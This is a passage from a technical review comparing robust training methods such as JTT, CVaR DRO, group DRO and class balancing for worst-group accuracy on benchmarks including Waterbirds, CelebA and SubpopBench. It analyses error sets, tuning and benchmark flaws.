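| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% | 15.9 | 5% |
| CelebA | blond men | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 10.4 | 9% |
| MultiNLI | neutral, with negation | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 2.2 | 29% |
| CivilComments | toxic, mentions Christians | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% | 8.6 | 11% |

The error set contains most of the worst group, but most examples in the set come from other groups. Even on Waterbirds, these make up four out of five upweighted images.

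On MultiNLI, JTT's first model misclassified nearly a third of the training data, so a random set of the same size would have included 29% of the worst group. JTT's upweighting factor of 6 raises that group's share of the total weight only from 1.0% to about 1.7%. This may be why JTT closed less of the gap to group DRO here than on the other datasets. But low weight cannot be the whole explanation, because group balancing gives the same sentence pairs a sixth of the total weight and gained nothing in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

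### The first model's mistakes follow the class

On CivilComments, the error set is almost exactly the set of toxic comments. All eight groups of toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention, while all eight non-toxic groups are less than 0.1 times as common. The error set and the toxic comments each make up 11.3% of the training data. The first model had therefore learned little more than to call every comment non-toxic. Upweighting its mistakes by 6 gives toxic comments a little over 40% of the total weight, close to the 50% they would get from class balancing.

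CelebA shows a similar pattern. Blond women have an enrichment of 5.4, and because they far outnumber blond men, they make up about three quarters of the error set. Blond people overall make up about 85% of it, compared with 15% of the training data. After upweighting by 50, blond people account for about 72% of the weight. This probably explains much of JTT's loss of average accuracy, since most of the test photographs show people who are not blond. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) found, using Cramér's V, a correlation measure for categories, that JTT's inferred groups were more strongly associated with hair color, the class, than with gender, the spurious attribute.

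On Waterbirds, the published figures imply an error set of about 257 images: 136 waterbirds on water, 68 landbirds on water, 49 waterbirds on land and 4 landbirds on land. More than half are waterbirds on water, even though these fit the spurious correlation. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, since only 23% of the training images show waterbirds and the first model leans toward predicting landbirds.

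The imbalance also limits a formula from Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples that fit the spurious correlation. If the first model follows the spurious feature in all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases, it errs on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples that fit and $1-\epsilon$ of those that don't. Bayes' rule then gives the share of the error set that goes against the correlation:

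$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, minority examples would make up 72% of the error set. They made up about 46% of JTT's error set on Waterbirds. The first model erred on 13% of waterbirds on water and 0.1% of landbirds on land, so no single $\epsilon$ fits both groups. It also classified most landbirds on water correctly, whereas a model that used only the background would have gotten them wrong.

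### The swap and removal tests

Liu and colleagues then changed the Waterbirds error set and retrained the second model. When they replaced every example in the set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 86.0%. When they removed the waterbirds on water, it fell to 80.7%. The mix of groups therefore seems to matter much more than the particular images.

The swap is a weak test for waterbirds on land, because the error set already contained 49 of the 56 and a random replacement was usually one of the same images. It is more informative for waterbirds on water, where the error set contained 136 of 1,057. The first model had misclassified those 136, and random images from the same group worked about as well.

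The weights explain why removing them hurt. The table shows each group's share of the total weight, calculated from the reconstructed error set and the factor of 100 by which JTT upweights errors on this dataset.

| Group | Average loss | Class balancing | JTT | JTT without waterbirds on water in the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 2.5% | 16% | 29% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 47.5% | 48% | 6% |
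| Landbirds on water | 4% | 2.5% | 23% | 41% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 47.5% | 13% | 23% |

In the original data, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have water backgrounds. Under JTT's weights the figures are 75% and 64%, so the background is only weakly correlated with the type of bird. Removing the waterbirds with water backgrounds from the error set changes the figures to 18% and 64%, which creates a spurious correlation in the opposite direction.

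Another experiment upweighted only the examples that go against the correlation, identified from the true group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, better than average-loss training but far below the 86.7% and 81.1% that JTT reached by upweighting its less precise error set. On CelebA, the examples that go against the correlation include non-blond women, the largest group, so upweighting them doesn't correct the shortage of blond examples.

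Another test on Waterbirds took the images upweighted by JTT that fit the correlation and replaced them with random images that also fit it, without regard to class. Accuracy fell significantly. About 136 of the 140 original images were waterbirds, compared with about 32 in a random draw, so the replacement undid the class balance. Liu and colleagues suggest that JTT's particular images may be informative, but they also mention the change in class balance, which is enough to explain the result.

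These tests suggest that JTT works as approximate rebalancing. Its weights are close to those of class balancing on CivilComments, and on CelebA they shift in the same direction but go further. On Waterbirds, however, JTT gives waterbirds on land about six times the weight that class balancing gives them. Class labels alone cannot produce those weights, so the mistakes there carry information about the background.

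### A fixed error set and a moving tail

JTT's error set stays fixed, while CVaR's tail changes during training. To test whether this difference matters, Liu and colleagues trained JTT's second model on Waterbirds and replaced the error set every $K$ epochs with the model's current mistakes. They retuned the other settings for each $K$.

| Epochs between updates ($K$) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | Never (standard JTT) |
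|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% | 86.7% |
| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% | 93.3% |

Updating the error set frequently lowers worst-group accuracy by 10 to 15 points, but updating it every 30 or 50 epochs does not. The exact threshold means little, because accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the update interval $K$ and the results come from a single dataset without error bars. Liu and colleagues leave the cause open. A plausible mechanism is that once the model learns an image, the image leaves the error set and its weight drops by a factor of 100. The model then forgets the image, which returns to the error set at the next update.

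They also tracked which examples were in CVaR's tail during training. On Waterbirds, with $\alpha=0.2$, they report that the share of the tail made up of waterbirds on land fluctuated between 1% and 10%, and that at some points only 20% of that group was in the tail. The 10% figure cannot be exact, because a tail of 20% of the training set holds 959 images, and all 56 waterbirds on land would make up only 5.8% of it. On MultiNLI, with $\alpha=0.5$, the worst group's presence in the tail declined steadily during training.

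The result on CelebA is harder to explain. The best $\alpha$ was 0.00852, which made the tail the same size as the group of blond men, but blond men made up only 13% of it. Low precision cannot explain why CVaR's worst-group accuracy was 64.4% against JTT's 81.1%, because blond men receive an even smaller share of the weight under JTT, roughly 8%. The methods differ in how steadily they weight the group. JTT keeps 95% of the blond men upweighted throughout and continues to train on the easy photographs, while CVaR trains on less than 1% of the data at any moment.

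*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) provides an independent check on what CVaR selects by restricting the reweighting to simple functions of the network's features and the label, much as Lahoti and colleagues' adversary does. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the 10% of examples with the highest weights identified the minority group with better precision than CVaR's did. When the researchers relaxed the restriction, precision and recall fell toward CVaR's. Since little else changed, this is good evidence that CVaR's tail is diluted because it can include any high-loss example.

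Wrong labels make the problem worse for both methods. On an artificial dataset with mislabeled examples, JTT mainly upweighted the mislabeled ones, and the model memorized them. With random label errors in Waterbirds and CelebA, the restricted method did clearly better than JTT and CVaR. Swapping examples within groups would presumably make a difference in such data, because replacing a mislabeled image with a correctly labeled one would improve the training set.

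### How precise the selection needs to be

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, selects examples differently but finds the same pattern of high recall and low precision. The method trains a model to convergence on Waterbirds, blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. It flagged about 70% of the images in each of the two groups that go against the correlation, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. But only 169 of the 462 flagged images were counterexamples, because 255 came from the 3,498 landbirds on land. Garg and colleagues warn that a small error rate on a very large group can produce more false positives than there are examples in the whole rare group.

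Kumar then gave equal total weight to the flagged and unflagged images of each class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. Kumar concludes that recall matters more than precision, since upweighting an ordinary image does little harm. The scheme also balances the classes, so the flags' share of the gain is unknown without a run that balances only the classes. The results come from one random seed.

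*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) argues instead for precision. Its method inferred groups with higher precision than the alternatives on almost all datasets and had better worst-group accuracy under several training algorithms. It also had high recall, so the comparison does not establish how much of the accuracy gain came from precision.

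An ablation in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) measures the gain from better identification. The method trains a small linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. It removes class information from the features before training the first model, which forces that model to rely on the spurious feature. Without this step, worst-group accuracy was 81.6% on Waterbirds and 70.0% on CelebA. With it, accuracy was 84.3% and 91.1%, compared with 86.8% and 91.5% using true group labels. Better identification therefore added 21 points on CelebA but less than 3 on Waterbirds. This fits the makeup of JTT's error sets, which mostly track hair color on CelebA but already contain much of the background information on Waterbirds.

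Selecting a model's mistakes fails to find rare cases when they are easy to classify. Garg and colleagues route the examples that a first model gets wrong to separate "hard" branches of a classifier. These branches captured 82.2% of landbirds on water, 74.4% of waterbirds on land and 73.3% of blond men. Garg and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, with the digit 8 appearing at 5% of its usual frequency. The first model classified many of the 8s correctly, so selecting its mistakes missed them. On these digits, average-loss training reached 93.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 92.2% for JTT.

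Group labels can also make it almost irrelevant which examples a method selects. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) split the Waterbirds training set in half according to how strongly a network's features support each image's label. Its reported accuracy at detecting counterexamples implies that about 95% of them fell into the weakly supported half. That half contains about 2,400 images and the whole training set has 240 counterexamples, so at most 10% of the images in the half can be counterexamples. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9% when the split came from the network being trained and 69.0% when it came from a separate frozen network. Refitting the last layer on validation data balanced by group raised these to 90.3% and 90.6%.

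## Independent comparisons with well-tuned simple baselines

JTT's extra weight nearly balances the classes on CivilComments and shifts them toward balance on CelebA. If JTT mainly rebalances classes, a developer could skip the first model and balance them directly. Liu and colleagues left class balancing out of their main comparison, but two later studies included it and gave every method the same tuning budget.

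### Seven methods and one search

Idrissi and colleagues compared average-loss training, JTT and group DRO with reweighting and subsampling, each done by class and by group. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (the strength of the $\ell_2$ penalty), plus JTT's own settings. They trained every combination five times, for up to 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the text datasets. They kept the combination and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even the methods that train without group labels used those labels to choose settings and epochs. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent, averaged over the five runs.

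| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | no | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | no | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | no | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
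| Group subsampling | yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

JTT's mean is only 0.6 points above that of average-loss training, and JTT did better than average-loss training only on CivilComments. Its error set there was almost exactly the set of toxic comments, and class reweighting gained about as much (6.2 points against JTT's 6.5). Class reweighting also took 39 minutes per epoch, compared with 74 for JTT, and had four settings to tune instead of six. JTT's five runs on CelebA had a standard deviation of 7.7 points, so its deficit against average-loss training there is uncertain, and class reweighting's 7.3-point lead over JTT is only about two standard errors.

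Among the methods that train with group labels, group DRO has the highest mean, but only because of MultiNLI, where it beat the best balancing method by 8.4 points. That gap is reliable, since the standard deviations were 1.0 point or less and Sagawa and colleagues had found an even larger gap. Over the other three datasets, group DRO averages 81.3%, the same as group reweighting and about a point below group subsampling.

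Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing the groups is too strong a remedy for the negation words in MultiNLI. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one, so the model has to learn other features anyway. Group subsampling keeps 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Group reweighting keeps them all but draws each of the 1,521 rarest pairs about 23 times per epoch. Group DRO adjusts each group's weight according to its loss, so it can rebalance less strongly. The explanation is plausible, but their only direct support for it is one sentence pair that they describe as cherry-picked.

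The other exception is class subsampling, which did worse than average-loss training on three of the four datasets and fell ten points behind it on CivilComments. Idrissi and colleagues think subsampling may discard the few examples of the worst group. That can't happen to waterbirds on land or blond men, because they belong to the smaller class, which subsampling keeps in full. It can happen to rare groups in the larger class, such as landbirds on water, which would shrink from 184 images to about 56. On CivilComments the method also throws away 87% of the non-toxic comments, which may be enough to explain its poor result there.

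The MultiNLI results also give a rough measure of the noise. The three classes are so close in size that class subsampling removes only 309 pairs, so it is nearly the same as average-loss training, yet it scored 2.7 points lower. The most likely cause is chance in the search, which drew different random settings for the two methods. A gap of two or three points on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of a difference between objectives, even after 50 settings and five runs each. Good settings can also be scarce. The five best settings for class reweighting on CivilComments ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%, while the five best for each method that trains on group labels were never more than 2.7 points apart.

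### Why the average-loss baseline moved

Idrissi and colleagues found no gain from JTT on CelebA, although the original paper's 33.9-point gain had looked too large for tuning to explain. Compared with the original paper, their JTT scored a few points lower and their average-loss model more than 30 points higher. The table compares average-loss results from three papers that all used ResNet-50 or BERT and chose models by worst-group validation accuracy.

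| Dataset | Average loss, Sagawa and colleagues | Average loss, Liu and colleagues | Average loss, Idrissi and colleagues | JTT's lead, Liu and colleagues | JTT's lead, Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 72.6 | 85.5 | +14.1 | +0.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 47.2 | 79.7 | +33.9 | −4.1 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 67.9 | 67.6 | +4.7 | −0.1 |
| CivilComments | – | 57.4 | 61.3 | +11.9 | +6.5 |

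The baseline's score hardly changed on MultiNLI, where everybody fine-tunes BERT for a few epochs, but it changed a great deal on the photographs, where there are more training choices to make. On CelebA, the five best average-loss combinations in Idrissi and colleagues' search all used a weight decay of 0.1 and batches of 128 images, and they scored between 75.4% and 80.8%. Strong weight decay evidently helps, but it can't explain the whole improvement, because Sagawa and colleagues used the same coefficient on CelebA and got 37.8% with average-loss training. The other possible explanations are the learning rate, to which most methods were very sensitive, and the freedom to keep whichever of 60 epochs looked best.

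Idrissi and colleagues did not separate these causes, but one of their ablations is relevant. When they allowed only models with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping, average-loss training lost 9.4 points, averaged over the four datasets. If the whole drop came from CelebA, its figure would have fallen by about 38 points to 42%, close to the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for their standard settings. So weight decay and the choice of epoch could account for the entire difference, but the published average doesn't show whether they do.

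The strong baseline has two weaknesses. First, Idrissi and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy, so readers can't tell how much average accuracy the 79.7% model gave up. A model that leans toward answering "blond" does better on blond men and worse on most other people. Second, picking the epoch by worst-group accuracy uses group labels, which may provide some of the benefit expected from a tail objective. Both weaknesses apply equally to JTT in the same table, so the comparison between the two methods is still valid, but 79.7% is a poor guide to what ordinary average-loss training achieves.

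### Long training with a weak penalty

The same ablation tests the reweighting theorem from the section on proofs. Under that theorem, a model that fits every training example converges to the same solution however the examples are weighted. The table gives mean worst-group accuracy over the four datasets, first with free tuning and then with the weak penalty and no early stopping.

| Method | Free tuning | Weak penalty, no early stopping | Loss |
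|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 73.5 | 64.1 | 9.4 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 64.2 | 9.9 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2 | 69.7 | 6.5 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6 | 61.1 | 8.5 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 66.4 | 12.0 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 77.3 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 70.2 | 10.3 |

Group subsampling and group reweighting both aim to balance the groups, and with free tuning they were half a point apart. Without regularization, subsampling scored 11 points higher than reweighting and 7 points higher than group DRO, as the theory predicts for models that fit all their training data. Removing examples isn't enough by itself. Class subsampling also removes them, but it leaves the link between class and attribute in the remaining data, and it lost 8.5 points.

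Group subsampling is also faster, taking 5 minutes per epoch compared with 33 for group reweighting and 39 for group DRO, because it trains on much less data. On CelebA, it keeps 5,548 of 162,770 photographs.

Idrissi and colleagues add that reweighting behaves much like subsampling if training stops early. Reweighting draws examples with replacement, so after $k$ draws from a group of $N$ examples the model has seen on average

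$$N\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac1N\big)^k\Big)$$

different ones. On Waterbirds their best group-reweighted model stopped after three epochs. If each group supplies a quarter of the draws, the model has by then seen each waterbird on land about 64 times, and it has never seen more than a third of the landbirds on land.

The paper uses CelebA as its example and reports that 44% of majority photographs have been seen after three epochs. The formula gives 44% after one epoch and 83% after three, and the table of best settings lists six epochs for that model. Unless an epoch in these runs was much shorter than a pass through the data, training on CelebA only weakly resembles subsampling.

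### Twenty methods on twelve datasets

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, SubpopBench, with 20 methods, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. The datasets are the four standard ones, three collections of chest X-rays, a set of clinical notes from which the model predicts whether a patient will die, and four more image collections, including NICO++. For each method they tried 16 random settings per dataset and reran the best one with three random seeds.

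Their main results assume no group labels for training or validation, so they chose models by accuracy on the worst class. Methods that need groups treat each class as a group, which turns group DRO into DRO over classes. The table shows worst-group accuracy for a selection of methods. The last column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out CelebA and CheXpert, one of the X-ray collections.

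| Method | Mean of 12 datasets | CelebA | CheXpert | Mean of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | 52.9 | 53.0 | 13.7 | 56.8 |
| CVaR DRO | 57.8 | 60.2 | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| Average loss | 59.9 | 57.6 | 41.7 | 61.9 |
| JTT | 60.1 | 48.3 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| Class resampling | 64.3 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 62.4 |
| DRO over classes | 64.5 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 63.1 |
| Classifier retraining, class-balanced | 66.1 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 64.9 |

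None of the three methods that look for hard examples clearly beat average-loss training. CVaR DRO fell two points behind, mostly because of two text datasets, where it scored 48.2% against 66.4% on MultiNLI and 65.6% against 80.4% on the clinical notes. It gained 6.4 points on Waterbirds and 8.5 on CheXpert. JTT gained 18.7 points on CheXpert but lost 9.3 on CelebA and 12.2 on CivilComments. It had done well on both of those datasets in its own paper, where Liu and colleagues tuned it with group labels, which are unavailable in this setting.

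Class resampling raised the mean across the twelve datasets by 4.4 points, but over nine tenths of that gain came from CelebA and CheXpert. On the other ten, the average gain was less than half a point. Resampling works well when the problem is a rare class. That seems to be the case on CheXpert, where average-loss training classified 41.7% of its worst group correctly and every class-balancing method in the study reached at least 68%.

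The MultiNLI results again show the size of the noise. Class weights change almost nothing on this dataset, yet average-loss training scored 66.4%, class resampling scored 66.8%, and several class-weighting schemes scored between 63.6% and 64.2%. Averaging over 12 datasets reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so the 0.2-point gap between DRO over classes and class resampling isn't meaningful. The gap of about six points between classifier retraining and average-loss training is harder to attribute to chance.

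### Retraining only the classifier

Classifier retraining trains the whole network on average loss and then refits only the last layer on balanced data. The three versions that Yang and colleagues tested averaged between 65.4% and 66.2%, the highest averages in the study. The versions can still differ a lot on a single dataset. On Waterbirds, one reached 89.0% and another 76.3%.

To find out why the approach works, Yang and colleagues trained the feature extractor and the last layer separately, each with or without balancing. They grouped the datasets by which of four faults was the main one in the training data. Spurious correlation and attribute imbalance, in which some attributes are rare, both distort the middle factor of the Bayes formula in the first section. Class imbalance distorts $P(y)$. In the fourth type, some attributes in the test data are missing from the training data. The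 table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in points, compared with average-loss training.

| Fault in the training data | Balancing the feature extractor | Balancing the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For the first two faults, a network trained on average loss has evidently learned features good enough for the rare group, but its last layer combines them badly. This agrees with the gains that Chaudhuri and colleagues got from refitting the last layer, which takes little compute. With rare attributes, balancing the last layer did nothing and balancing the features helped slightly. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that average-loss features are good enough only for some kinds of shift.

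No method helped much with unseen attributes. Three datasets in the benchmark contain them: ImageNetBG, which tests whether a classifier depends on image backgrounds; Living17, which tests 17 classes on unfamiliar subtypes; and NICO++. Averaged over the three, worst-group accuracy was 46.5% for average-loss training, 45.3% for JTT, 43.3% for CVaR DRO and 48.0% for the best version of classifier retraining. Four methods gained 3.4 to 5.4 points on Living17. Two of them, DRO over classes and class resampling, lost more on NICO++ than they gained on Living17. The other two, both versions of classifier retraining, lost only 1.7 points on NICO++.

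Every method in the comparison that works through the loss, whether it balances or trains on the tail, multiplies the weight of examples already in the training set. A kind of case with no examples there has no loss to upweight, so these methods can't train the model on it directly. The training set can still help indirectly if what the model learns from other cases carries over.

Worst-group accuracy rose consistently when Yang and colleagues started from networks pretrained on larger image collections, moving from ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes to its 21,000-class version and then to a bigger set called SWAG. The choice of architecture had mixed effects on images, and on text the basic BERT model was competitive with the alternatives. These models all predate 2023, so the trend may not carry over in detail to later ones, though more varied pretraining data is one of the few things that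 could supply the missing cases.

### The cost in precision

Worst-group accuracy is a kind of recall, so it doesn't measure how often the model wrongly assigns other cases to the same class. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured worst-case precision. Precision for a class is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision of any class. In the datasets they plot, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, and the relationship was nearly linear.

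An invented example shows how this comes about. Of 10,000 X-rays, 1,000 show a disease. Model A finds 500 of the sick patients and raises 100 false alarms. Model B finds 800 and raises 1,800 false alarms.

| | Accuracy on sick patients | Accuracy on healthy patients | Precision of a positive answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 99% | 83% | 94% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 31% | 80% |

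B's worst-class accuracy is 30 points higher than A's, but a doctor who acts on B's positive answers will be wrong more than two times in three. With nine healthy patients for every sick one, class balancing makes each missed disease count nine times as much as a false alarm, which pushes a model from A toward B. That may be the right trade in a screening test with a cheap follow-up, but not if the treatment is dangerous. A developer can get much of the same effect from an average-loss model without retraining, by lowering the probability threshold at which it answers "sick".

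Some of the large gains in this literature are probably of this kind. In the JTT paper, the method's gain on blond men came with about 1,500 extra mistakes overall, which a comparison of worst-group accuracy alone does not show.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Studies since 2025 mostly report that group DRO and methods derived from it beat average-loss training by a wide margin, but it is often unclear how much of that margin balancing would have closed. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict income on the Adult census data, with six groups that combine race and income class. Worst-group accuracy was 8% for average-loss training, 56% for group DRO and 61% for their own method, which also guards against changes within each group. A robust objective that ignores groups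 and protects against small changes in the inputs reached 3%.

The average-loss model scored about 55% with each group weighted equally, and its best and worst groups were more than 90 points apart. A model that answers "low income" almost every time would produce this pattern, because it would be right about nearly everyone in three of the groups and wrong about nearly everyone in the other three. Only 24% of the people in the data have a high income. Class balancing is the standard remedy for this kind of imbalance, but the paper doesn't include it as a baseline. The study shows that group DRO beats a model that has hardly learned the rare class, but it doesn't test whether group DRO beats class balancing.

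Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, report gains from a method that needs no group labels. They start from TabPFN, a network pretrained to read a labeled table and predict the label of a new row from the rows it attends to. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Take the network's internal representation of every training row and, within each class, sort the rows into clusters. The selection rule chose two clusters per class on every dataset.
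2. Treat each cluster as a group and train with group DRO.
3. Update only a small component that rescales how a new row attends to the labeled ones. It has 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the model.

On five tabular datasets, the original TabPFN had a mean worst-group accuracy of 47.9%. Fine-tuning it on average loss gave 48.0%, while fine-tuning it with group DRO on estimated groups gave 72.6%. An ordinary network trained using group DRO with the true group labels reached 71.8%. Switching from average loss to group DRO added 20 to 25 points whichever part of TabPFN was updated, so the choice of objective mattered far more than the choice of parameters to train.

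This gain, too, may come partly from class balancing, because group DRO with the same number of clusters in each class starts with equal weight on the classes, while average-loss fine-tuning does not. Gains were smaller on ACS Income, a larger set of census records, where the method raised worst-group accuracy from 66.8% to 71.1% over three states. In one of them, Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy fell from 77.0% with the original TabPFN to 70.9% with the robust version. Using eight clusters per class instead of two also lowered the mean on the five datasets from 72.6% to 61.4%.

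This seems to contradict Gardner and colleagues, who found that tree ensembles trained on average loss matched or beat robust methods on tabular data. In Kim and colleagues' tables, the tree ensemble XGBoost reaches only 46.0% on the worst group over the five datasets. The two teams define groups differently. Gardner and colleagues combine two attributes, such as race and sex, so each group contains both classes in roughly their natural proportions. Kim and colleagues combine an attribute with the label, so the worst group usually consists entirely of one class, probably the rare one. A model trained without balancing the classes does badly on such a group by construction. This difference in definition may explain much of the apparent disagreement about whether robust training helps.

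Group DRO beat one form of balancing in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025). That baseline refits the last layer on a group-balanced part of the training data. On CelebA, it reached 80.7% accuracy on the worst group, and group DRO reached 89.3%. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracies were within half a point of each other, and the refitted model had better average accuracy, 97.0% against 92.7%. The paper did not test a fully trained balanced network, which Idrissi and colleagues had found to reach 84% to 86% on CelebA. Compared with that result, group DRO's lead would be three to five points, not much more than the noise in a single dataset. The paper reports 47.7% for average-loss training on CelebA, about 32 points below the result of a wide search four years earlier.

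### Faults in the benchmarks

If balanced subsets do as well as elaborate methods, the benchmarks may be at fault. Idrissi and colleagues ask whether the benchmarks reflect a real problem, and note that tasks a model can solve with a few hundred or a few thousand examples may be too easy. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* also casts doubt on the benchmarks, finding that the best method on one dataset can be among the worst on another.

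Some of the test data are also unreliable. Waterbirds labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose 3.5 points, from 90.6% to 94.1%. On the uncorrected data, only 0.6 points had separated four of the methods that used group labels. In SubpopBench, several methods score exactly 33.3% or exactly 25.0% on the worst group of NICO++, with no variation between seeds. These scores suggest that the group has only a few test images, so one image can change the score by many points.

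The standard test sets are also easier for every method because their rare cases look like the rare cases in the training data. Jo and colleagues removed this similarity. For Waterbirds, they kept only waterfowl in the training images of waterbirds on land and only seabirds in the corresponding test images. For CelebA, the blond men in the training images had no glasses, while those in the test images wore them. They then compared methods that all had correct group labels.

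Their own method extends group DRO. For each training example, it takes the representation in the network's last hidden layer, shifts it a little in the direction that raises the loss, and trains on the shifted version. The maximum shift is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, so on Waterbirds it is about eight times as large for the rarest group as for the most common one. The table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA, averaged over three runs.

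| Method | Standard CelebA | CelebA with glasses only in the test group |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer refitted on group-balanced data | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| Group DRO | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.4 | 72.1 |

The new method beat group DRO by about one point on the standard data and by about 12 on the altered data. The altered test group must be small, since the usual test set has only 180 blond men and few of them can be wearing glasses, so the exact figures are not very reliable. The drop of about 30 points for both older methods is still too large to dismiss. On Waterbirds, the change of species hurt group DRO much less. It scored 91.7%, compared with 94.1% on the original split with corrected labels.

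Two photographs of blond men can differ by something as small as a pair of glasses. Group DRO had the correct group label for every training example and put extra weight on the right group, but it still misclassified about 40% of new photographs from that group.

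## Group labels used to choose among trained models

JTT, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure need no group labels on the training data. But in most of the comparisons so far, researchers used group labels on a validation set (data held back from training) to choose each method's settings and stopping point. The methods do much worse when those labels are missing.

### Choosing by average accuracy

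Liu and colleagues tuned three methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, once by average validation accuracy and once by worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
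| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without the group labels, JTT did about as well as the models that Sagawa and colleagues trained on average loss with standard settings, which reached 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Learning from Failure did far worse than those models on both datasets.

Average accuracy is a poor criterion for choosing among models trained with these methods, because the methods improve rare groups at the expense of common ones. JTT's best CelebA model lost 7.6 points of average accuracy, so choosing the model with the highest average would exclude it. Liu and colleagues also found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker $\ell_2$ penalty and more epochs, the conditions under which example weights lose their effect. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well only when its first model trained for about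 40 to 60 epochs, and average accuracy does not reliably identify that range.

Idrissi and colleagues ran the same test on their seven methods. Choosing models by average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by between 10.4 and 24.4 points for every method. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over the four standard datasets, with the first column calculated from the published drops.

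| Method | Group labels in training | Chosen by average accuracy | Chosen by worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | no | 57.9 | 73.5 |
| JTT | no | 54.4 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | no | 63.1 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | no | 45.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | yes | 61.2 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | yes | 68.4 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 65.6 | 80.5 |

Replacing average-loss training with JTT gained 0.6 points when validation group labels were available and lost 3.5 when they were not. Validation group labels added 15.6 points to average-loss training. Average-loss training with group labels only for validation reached 73.5%, compared with 65.6% for group DRO with labels only for training, even though the training sets are several times larger. CelebA's validation set, for example, has 19,867 photographs, about an eighth as many as its training set.

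The gap between the columns probably grows with the number of models a developer chooses from, since a larger set creates more chances for a bad criterion to lead to a bad choice.

### How many labeled examples it takes

The validation sets in these experiments are not tiny, so Liu and colleagues tested how far they could shrink them before JTT's tuning failed.

| Share of the validation set | All | 1/5 | 1/10 | 1/20 |
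|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 86.7 | 84.0 | 86.9 | 76.0 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 82.2 |

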